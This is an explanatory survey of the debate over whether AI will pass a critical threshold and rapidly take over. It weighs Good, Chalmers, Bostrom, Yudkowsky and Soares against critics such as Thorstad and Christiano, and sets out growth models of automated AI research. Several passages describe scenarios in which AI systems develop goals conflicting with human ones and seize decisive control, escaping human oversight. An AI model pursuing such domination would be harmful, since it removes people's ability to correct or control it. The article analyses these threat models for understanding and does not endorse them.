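# Arguments Against a Critical Threshold After Which AI Suddenly Takes Over, and the Replies

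## What the threshold claim says

A critical capability threshold is a level of ability in artificial intelligence (AI) beyond which progress or power would abruptly change in kind. People who expect one usually say that AI will become good enough at AI research to improve itself, that each improved version will do the next round of work better and faster, and that within months or less the systems will be so far ahead of people that AI decides the course of history. Writers call this an intelligence explosion, or the singularity. Critics expect progress to stay gradual, to be slowed by shortages of computing power, experiments and time, and to leave people able to respond. The idea is about sixty years old, and few academics discussed it for most of that time, but the heads of large AI companies now discuss it in public.

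### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage that the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (2010). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He also believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

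Chalmers's quotation leaves out the end of Good's sentence, where Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (flyingpenguin, *Good 1964*). Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

Chalmers restates the argument as three premises so that a critic can see which one to deny. He distinguishes AI of at least human level, AI smarter than the smartest human ("AI+"), and superintelligence ("AI++"), which is as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that AI will arrive, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Good's reasoning supports the last step. Chalmers takes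 "soon after" to mean "within decades", so his version of the argument does not require an overnight change.

The claim that the takeover would be sudden comes partly from a separate idea, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop the process at some point, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

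Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned an argument about intelligence into one about power. Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. Katja Grace's chapter summary *Superintelligence 6* gives his three speeds: minutes to days is fast, months or years is moderate, decades or centuries is slow. (Usage has loosened since, and a takeoff of a few months now counts as fast.) Bostrom models the process with one equation:

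Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to supply most of it. From then on, each gain in intelligence also increases the effort behind the next gain, so growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises too. Grace lists as one step of the argument that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. She writes that she does not think the argument as a whole holds.

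A fast takeoff is a political matter because it could give someone a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defines this, in a passage quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, as a lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" may be a state, a company or an AI system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that whoever holds such a lead could use it to stop every other AI program by force. This would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top.

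Bostrom gives an example of how an ordinary lead could become decisive. Suppose a takeoff takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and one project starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the rival is still three months short of the crossover.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the bluntest recent version of the claim. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect sufficiently capable AIs to develop goals of their own that conflict with human ones. The publisher's description of the book adds that the contest "wouldn't even be close". Lawfare quotes the book's claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

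That claim is conditional, and it doesn't specify how suddenly superintelligence has to arrive. Lawfare's account describes automated AI research as one of several routes to it. A reader could reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still have to answer the book's main argument.

Forethought, a research organisation, gives the clearest current statement of the threshold in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* It reports that some analysts place the "critical threshold" at systems able to run the entire cycle of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. Such systems would quickly build better ones, which would build better ones still. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) uses the same term for a general audience in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* and adds that crossing the threshold "is not inevitable".

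Recursive self-improvement alone is not a threshold. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all of the work of improving AI to AI doing most of it. By that definition, the process began some time ago, and the dispute is over whether it will become a runaway process.

### Four claims in one

The full story contains four claims, and each can be true while others are false.

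- Jump: at some level of ability, AI leaps well above its earlier trend. (The usual ground for expecting this is the gulf in achievement between apes and humans, whose brains are much alike.)
- Acceleration: AI that helps to build better AI makes progress faster and faster.
- Concentration: one system or one developer gets far enough ahead to overpower everyone else.
- Control: AI systems, in place of humans, come to determine what happens.

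A jump in AI capability does not require accelerating progress. Finding a single missing insight could lift AI far above the trend, after which progress might return to its old pace.

Acceleration does not have to end in concentration either. If five laboratories are a few months apart and all of them speed up, they may stay within reach of one another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced system might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals who have only today's AI, but none over rivals who are one capability level behind. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) also denies that there must be an absolute level of capability at which an AI becomes dominant, because dominance depends on its lead over the others. Bostrom's example is the natural reply, because in it the lead grows on its own. So concentration depends a good deal on how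 steep the acceleration is. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took roughly this position in a comment under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He thought very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Power can become concentrated while humans remain in charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", by which he means an advantage held by governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, warns that a few individuals controlling superhuman AIs would hold more power than anyone in history. Control could also pass to AI without any concentration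 of power, if thousands of organisations each gradually handed their decisions to different systems.

It therefore matters which part of the claim a critic attacks. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, provisionally accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would gain a decisive advantage. He disputes acceleration, arguing that a program cannot make itself much better at prediction by rewriting its own code, because better prediction also takes faster hardware and new data from outside. If he is right, a system could not gain a decisive advantage through that kind of self-improvement, but his argument does not rule out a state reaching a decisive lead through sheer spending.

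Forecasters also disagree partly because they are predicting different things, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Some predict what AI will be able to do, others when organisations will deploy it or when society will change. In a 2023 survey that the review cites, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data, so agreeing on definitions does not end the dispute.

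### Sudden progress and fast progress

People debating takeoff often confuse speed with discontinuity, which is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. Progress can be extremely fast without such a jump.

A hypothetical index of AI ability stands at 1 today. No agreed index of this kind exists, and the numbers only illustrate the shape of growth in three cases. In the steady case, the index doubles once a year. In the accelerating case, it doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third, and so on. In the leaping case, it follows the steady path for four years, and then a single discovery doubles it eleven times at once.

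| End of year | Steady | Accelerating | Leaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 | 32,768 |

Suppose a forecaster at the end of year 4 assumes that the coming year will bring as many doublings as the last one did. In the accelerating case the forecast is 16,384, which is too low by a factor of two, and a forecaster who had noticed the pattern would have been exactly right. In the leaping case, which is the only discontinuity of the two, the forecast is 32, which is too low by a factor of 1,024.

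Both worlds nonetheless end up in the same place. If 1,000 were the level of the best human researchers, accelerating AI would reach it at about the end of year 4 and be more than thirty times higher a year later. The unit of time is also arbitrary, and if the years were months, the same smooth curve would take five months. So a critic who shows that AI does not leap has ruled out the last column but not the accelerating one.

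Continuity does provide warning. In the accelerating case, people encounter systems at 64 and 1,024 before they encounter one at 32,768, and can study, sell or regulate them. In the leaping case, nobody sees a system between 16 and 32,768. How useful the warning is depends on how long the stages in the middle rows last. The table also shows why a short record does little to distinguish the three cases, since all three columns read 2 after one year.

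A discontinuity can also be a sudden change in the rate of progress, with no immediate jump in ability. Forethought describes a threshold of this type, where progress becomes faster once research is fully automated. People who expect a continuous takeoff reply that AI will help a little with research before it helps a lot, so progress should speed up gradually. Formal growth models make this disagreement precise.

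### The science-fiction charge

Calling the threshold claim science fiction is often just a way to end a conversation, but the objection also contains an argument about how people judge probability. The idea does have roots in fiction. Chalmers finds an antecedent of the explosion in a 1932 short story by John Campbell, and credits the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing the term "singularity" in 1983. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can picture it, and decades of films have made a machine takeover very easy to picture. Adding details makes a story more vivid, but it cannot raise the probability that the whole story comes true. Someone who gives each of the four claims a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole sequence 24 percent, but few people come away from a gripping scenario with an estimate that low.

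So the charge is a good reason to give less weight to a story's appeal and ask what evidence remains without it. Failed forecasts also justify some doubt. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good expected, and Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021, which he later disowned, was also wrong. These failures are a reason to doubt confident predictions about timing, but they have little bearing on what such a machine would do once somebody built it.

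Yudkowsky and Soares reply that resemblance to fiction cannot show that a claim is false, in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?* on the companion website to their book, If Anyone Builds It. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt urging him to build one before Germany did. If Roosevelt had dismissed the idea because he knew it from Wells, he would have been badly wrong. Science-fiction authors, they write, "aren't prophets, but they also aren't anti-prophets", so the only way to judge a claim is to look at the arguments themselves.

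This is logically right, and the reply doesn't need to establish anything more. But the example was selected because it came true. Many imagined machines were never built, and one success doesn't show how often fiction turns out true. Wells also got the details wrong, as the website acknowledges, since his bomb burned for days. A sceptic could argue that the same might happen with AI, and that novelists were right about very powerful machines but made up the sudden takeover.

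By August 2026, critics could no longer attribute the claim mainly to novelists and outsiders. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected statements from prominent figures in the AI industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had been saying the same since January and repeated it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of "standing in the foothills". Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the phrase "the AI exponential", and his company said that its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

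These people see unreleased systems that outsiders do not, so their claims deserve some weight, but they also have money and reputations at stake in the technology. They were mostly asserting less than the full threshold claim, since Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development, which covers only acceleration. Axios also reported that the industry had not yet reached full recursive self-improvement, and that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

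## Arguments about the nature of intelligence

Some objections to a threshold concern what intelligence is and how it could grow, so they need no measurements of AI. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts the published criticism into four kinds: doubts about the assumed growth, bottlenecks, limits on self-improvement, and faults in how writers build and present arguments for catastrophe. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a detailed argument of the first kind, which concerns acceleration.

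### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes what is supposed to happen next. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The hypothesis predicts that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate, and keep doing so until it is several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the human level.
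2. Such a prediction is improbable at the outset, so it needs strong evidence.
3. There are several reasons to expect the growth to slow down.
4. The leading philosophical arguments for the hypothesis, by Chalmers and Bostrom, do not supply the evidence.
5. So nobody should currently place much confidence in it.

In a working paper with the same title, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence". In the journal version, Thorstad changed these to "undersupported" and "low credence". The revised claim is about the evidence so far, so better evidence could overturn it. Thorstad does not say that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

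A sudden takeover would require intelligence to grow very fast. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even if intelligence doubles every two years, it takes twenty years. Most versions of the hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's illustration, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

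The acceleration would also have to last. Thorstad argues that even a long period of acceleration is poor evidence that it will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 extended the accelerating trend to an infinite population in 2026. Demographers now expect the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

How improbable the hypothesis looks at the outset depends on what we compare it with. The growth of the world economy sped up over the past few centuries, and people who start from that history will find another acceleration less surprising than people who start from the history of single technologies, most of which level off. So the second premise is weaker than it sounds, because it puts the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion without establishing how much evidence they need.

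The case for a slowdown rests partly on the rising difficulty of research. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and each later catch takes longer. Because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, replacing human researchers with AI ones does not remove it. Many people who expect an explosion accept this and build it into their models. They reply that research labour could grow faster than the problems get harder, and whether it would is a quantitative question. Thorstad also expects physical limits, such as the size of atoms, and bottlenecks to slow progress. For example, if nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous but the rest does not speed up, the whole runs only ten times faster.

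Thorstad's remaining reason is more philosophical. He argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power, which has grown exponentially for decades. He cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. If intelligence lags this far behind computing power, an exponential rise in intelligence would require an even faster rise in computing power.

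Whether growth is "linear" or "exponential" depends on the measuring scale. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) uses this point to argue against the singularity, since exponential growth in intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But the point is an equally strong objection to Thorstad's argument. Chess ratings already behave like a logarithmic scale, since every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds exponentially.

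Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and writes that so far they have not. At least one candidate now exists, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the evaluation group METR's finding that this length has grown roughly exponentially for several years. That meets Thorstad's challenge as he worded it, though a few years of steady exponential growth is still far from sustained acceleration.

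### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Good's chain of machines designing better machines can continue at the same pace only if the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next. To meet this condition, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, according to which any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designers can design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

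Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of the mathematician Alan Turing. He writes that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that Turing designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad has two objections. The first is that the example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can agree that the thesis held then but deny that it will hold after many rounds of improvement. The second is that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. He sees no reason to call the gap in design ability small, since the computer is evidence that it was large.

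Both objections succeed against the example. They leave the thesis unsupported, which is all Thorstad needs for his argument, but they do not show that the thesis is false.

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it does not by itself imply an explosion. If each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations. That is 73 years if each generation takes a year, or about 17 months if each takes a week. Forethought proves that however large the gains per generation become, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generations also get shorter. The thesis concerns how much each generation improves, so anyone predicting a fast takeoff needs a separate argument about how long each generation takes.

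### Bostrom's falling difficulty

In Bostrom's equation, the rate of progress in AI is the effort going into it divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He assumes that the system's own effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. With constant recalcitrance this gives only exponential growth, so to get an explosion he also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Once the system is doing nearly all the work, doubling its intelligence doubles the effort and halves recalcitrance, so progress becomes four times as fast.

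Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could speed up the first computer emulation of a brain, train a system on far more text or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of this may happen, but sees no reason why the gains should be large and lasting enough for an intelligence explosion. He argues that the Library of Congress, Bostrom's example of a large body of text, is already part of human knowledge and "has only taken us so far". (No one has read all of it, however, so a system that had could still differ from any person.) Bostrom also suggests that a single clever piece of software might be the last missing step. Thorstad thinks this restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

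For numerical support, Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with past improvements in hardware and software. This would mean that recalcitrance falls in the way he needs. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, citing economists' estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that intelligence did not double along with capacity, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

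The eighteen-fold figure alone cannot support that conclusion, because it measures the effort behind each doubling, while recalcitrance is the effort behind each added unit. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity by about three million. Even with eighteen times the effort per doubling, each added unit of capacity took less than a hundred-thousandth as much effort at the end as at the start. If hardware capacity were intelligence, Bostrom's equation would still give runaway growth with the corrected figures. Thorstad's answer therefore depends almost entirely on his claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware, which in turn depends on the choice of scale.

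### Replies to Thorstad

The most direct published reply is *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought. They defend the singularity hypothesis by offering data and a mathematical model in support of strong growth, and by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They think the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it, and avoids the most serious objections.

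In the podcast *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* (Haimes, 2025), Thorstad discussed responses to his paper. He said the weak version of the singularity hypothesis claims only that AI will keep improving until it reaches general intelligence, not that its growth will accelerate or that machines will end up orders of magnitude ahead of humans. He called this "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion" and accused its supporters of backing away from what earlier writers had said.

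Thorstad is mostly right about the history of the term, since a 2012 anthology had made accelerating growth part of the definition. But which claim the term refers to matters little to a reader who wants to know what AI will do. If slower growth is enough to make AI dangerous, refuting the strong version removes less of the worry than the title of his paper suggests. A talk abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, takes a position between the two. It calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

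Thorstad agrees that some arguments for catastrophe don't depend on an intelligence explosion, and he commends the effort to build them. He thinks they are harder to make, because slower progress gives rivals time to compete for power and people time to react. So if his argument against an explosion succeeds, it also weakens the case that power would become concentrated.

### Whether there is one quantity to cross a line

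Thorstad grants his opponents the concept of general intelligence, but Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers connected with Google, dispute it in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in the journal *Science*. They reject the picture of a single mind that bootstraps itself to godlike power, and hold that intelligence has many dimensions and arises from relations between minds. In their view, human intelligence is itself a property of groups, so it is unclear what "human scale" means. If they are right, no single quantity could pass the human level at a particular moment.

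Their evidence is partly historical. Among primates, they write, intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language then let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand how they affected the wider economy, but the system as a whole was more intelligent than he was. On this account, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, without any improvement to the individual brain.

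The other evidence concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues examined two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that the written steps resemble a debate among several perspectives that question and correct one another. Nobody had trained the models to do this. The behaviour increased when developers rewarded a model only for correct answers, and strengthening this pattern showed that it contributed to the models' accuracy. This suggests that debate is a good way to reason. It is weaker evidence that intelligence must be spread over many minds, since a single network wrote all sides of each debate.

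The step from "many dimensions" to "no threshold" is the weakest in the essay. Military power also has many components and no natural unit, but countries still win and lose wars. Thorstad, although a sceptic himself, rejects this way of dismissing the problem. He told Haimes that if AI's results on a hundred different intelligence tests, exams and benchmarks rose faster and faster until they were far beyond the human level, being told that this is not really intelligence "is maybe not going to be very reassuring". There can be a threshold for a single ability that matters for the outcome, such as skill at AI research, even if there is none for intelligence as a whole.

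The essay gives a reason to expect uneven progress, with AI passing people at some tasks long before others, which makes a jump in everything at once less likely. It is most directly relevant to the concentration of power, because it describes a future with a very large number of systems and no dominant one.

### Apes, humans and the Moon

The best-known argument for a jump compares human and chimpanzee brains. A human brain is three or four times as large, but the two look much alike inside. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra part for engineering. If Anyone Builds It grants some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex in humans. Still, human ancestors got from one kind of brain to the other by small steps, and only humans went to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that at some point a modest improvement to the same basic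 machinery had enormous effects, and that the same can probably happen with AI.

They use nuclear fission to explain how a smooth process can have a threshold. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads to a certain number of new ones on average. If that number is 0.99 and the process starts with a thousand neutrons, on average less than one is left after a thousand rounds. If it is 1.01, there are about 21 million. Adding a little uranium moves the number smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01, and nothing unusual happens to any single neutron.

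This is a good answer to critics who think gradual inputs guarantee gradual results, but it does not show that intelligence behaves like uranium. The comparison with brain size also fits AI badly in one respect. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion, by an unofficial estimate. They cite this thousandfold growth in four years to show how quickly AI can grow by a factor of three or four. But a thousandfold increase is about five quadruplings, and although the models improved a great deal, no single quadrupling opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

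Proponents of a threshold reply that nobody knows where it lies for AI. Reaching it might take one more quadrupling, a new design and a decade of research, or a missing ability such as long-term memory. The reply is consistent, but it makes the claim hard to test, because no amount of growth without a leap would count against it.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano accepts that the human leap was sudden but denies that we can learn much about AI from it. Natural selection favoured whatever helped chimpanzees to survive and breed, which had little to do with science or building tools. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at technology may therefore have gone unused for millions of years because they brought the animals little benefit. When selection began to favour such abilities, they improved very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make AI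 more useful, so they should adopt each simple improvement soon after it becomes available, and usefulness should rise more steadily. This is one of Christiano's reasons for predicting a gradual takeoff.

Yudkowsky answered this in a 2021 written exchange with Christiano. He calls it an argument from ignorance, in which people reason that the circumstances were different, that the result may therefore be different, and that they may then return to their prior belief that progress is smooth. Yudkowsky thinks we can learn something about intelligence itself from human evolution, whatever selection favoured. He argues that if natural selection turned an ape into a creature that can master metallurgy and nuclear physics by adding a modest number of genes, then small changes in design can bring many abilities at once. He adds that having most of the parts does not bring most of the results, since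 by his estimate chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but less than a tenth of the impact.

Present-day AI training adjusts a network in a huge number of small steps and picks up many shallow patterns, and Yudkowsky concedes that this follows a somewhat smoother path than evolution did.

Yudkowsky argues that there is a small change with very large effects, and Christiano allows for this in his reply. They disagree about whether developers will find such changes early and one at a time, or late and all at once.

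Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, estimated a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. A comment on his essay, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, objects that such changes must have existed because humans evolved. It argues that the real question is whether human developers would miss them.

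Ngo was more doubtful on that question and gave only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to AI. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a discouraging book about them, *Perceptrons*. Developers also design AI only in outline. Training fills in the details, which nobody fully understands, so an important improvement could stay hidden. Ngo suspected that someone who had never seen culture would not have predicted how much chimpanzees stood to gain from it.

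However, "every" is a demanding standard, and developers could miss some improvements without any of those causing a leap. Ngo himself mentions a reason to expect smoother progress. People can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, so a system can be useful despite serious weaknesses, while an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive. He moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

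### The explanation from culture

Human brains stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a rocket, while human knowledge grew. This suggests a different reading of the ape comparison, in which the gap between a chimpanzee and an astronaut comes mostly from accumulated culture, and the difference in brains mattered because it allowed the accumulation to start.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap in ability is no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI. Other animals lose most of what they learn when they die, but humans pass it on, so each generation starts further ahead. Pope argues that this change explains the human leap. In his view, AI has no similar gain still to come, because AI systems train from the beginning on text that people have accumulated over centuries. Yudkowsky and Soares accept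 part of this in *If Anyone Builds It*, where they write that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

But the cultural account also has a threshold. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how the value of culture depends on accurate copying. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives about ten rounds of copying on average, compared with about twenty at 95 percent and about a hundred at 99 percent. So a small improvement in memory or imitation can suddenly make culture far more useful. If something similar holds for AI systems that learn from each other's work, a modest gain in reliability could have a large effect.

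It is also uncertain whether culture caused the leap. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, warns against inferring causes from present differences. Humans today are unusually good at absorbing knowledge from earlier generations, but that does not show that this ability set off the change. Similarly, chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but that does not show that their ancestors became chihuahuas because they were unusually harmless. According to the reply, this partly undermines Pope's conclusions about AI. It also undermines confident arguments for a threshold, since they too depend on a particular explanation of what made humans different.

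Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, considers it misleading to extend the ape comparison upwards and say that a superintelligence would be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees cannot understand human politics or science at all, whereas people have concepts that apply to any future intelligence. For instance, physics sets a minimum delay on messages between stars, however clever the sender. This is a fair correction to the idea that a superintelligence would be wholly incomprehensible, but people could understand the limits on a superintelligence and still be unable to beat it.

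### Whether a society of AI systems could outpace humans

If human power comes from groups and accumulated knowledge, AI systems may be well placed to acquire it. They can make exact copies of what they know, and Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into several versions, divide a task and recombine the results. The researchers write that "the intelligence explosion is already here" and expect eight billion people to live alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents and eventually trillions. At one trillion, there would be 125 agents for every person. Their essay does not rule out that such a society could do research much faster than humans can, and they take it for granted that intelligence will become "radically more powerful".

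How fast AI progress could accelerate depends on whether many copies of a researcher do proportionally more research than one. In the discussion underneath *rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and a critic consider an imaginary researcher called Ava. Kirk-Giannini expects a thousand copies of Ava to do about a thousand times as much research as one, because the copies could retrain in different specialities, and a company that keeps hiring humans has to settle for weaker candidates anyway. The critic thinks this holds for a few copies but not for many, because a company of Avas would all have the same blind spots, and science advances largely through disagreement between different people. If the critic is right, AI researchers would do less research than their number suggests, and progress would accelerate less.

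The *Science* essay's emphasis on distinct perspectives supports the critic. But the essay also reports that a single model can produce several opposed points of view, which suggests that copies need not all think alike, although these points of view may still share the model's mistakes. Developers could also mix models from different companies.

Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of this society, with institutions in which AI systems and humans check one another. That makes a single ruling machine less likely, but their example of the scribe shows that people can take part in a system without directing it. The scribe was indispensable to the grain accounts but could not see how the accounts affected the economy. Evans and colleagues also observe that corporations and states already act in ways that none of their members can fully control. People in a society of trillions of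 agents might likewise have work to do and a formal say, but be unable to follow most of what the society decides.

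## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Whether automated research labour could grow faster than the problems get harder is a quantitative question. Economists had equations for it long before anyone tried to fit them to AI. The models bear mainly on acceleration. They describe smooth growth, so they don't support a jump, and they don't address who controls the systems.

### The standard model

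Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the usual form of the model. (Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.) Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the research labour that goes into improving it. Then:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

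The left side is the speed at which software quality, A, rises. Researchers usually measure quality by efficiency, so if this year's algorithms match last year's results with a third of the computing power, A has tripled.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team can keep improving software quality at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, the team improves quality by the same amount every year, so the percentage growth rate halves each time quality doubles. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they are only 41 percent faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

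As long as humans do the research, better software does not create more researchers. Full automation closes the loop. Software that needs half as much computing power to run can run in twice as many copies on the same machines, so the automated workforce grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives:

Percentage growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. Economists summarise this in one number, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. This number is roughly how many times software quality doubles when research input doubles once. After automation, those doublings become new research input, so each doubling leads to one and a half more at r = 1.5, but only half of one at r = 0.5.

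The line at r = 1 is a kind of threshold between fields where ideas run out slowly and fields where they run out quickly. An AI system does not cross it by becoming more capable. The level of AI ability matters only because of the model's assumption that AI already does all of the research.

The equation also treats better software as equivalent to more researchers. This is exactly right if A measures the compute needed to run a system, but most data concern the compute needed to train one. More efficient training produces more capable systems, not more of them. To keep the equation, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains in capability, which they call potentially questionable.

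### How fast ideas get harder to find

There is strong evidence that β is above zero. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared growth in various industries, products and firms with the number of researchers behind it. Growth per researcher, which they call research productivity, was falling everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is the eighteen-fold fall for computer chips that Thorstad cites. Their 2017 working paper also reports falls of about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and 41-fold since the 1930s for the US economy as a whole.

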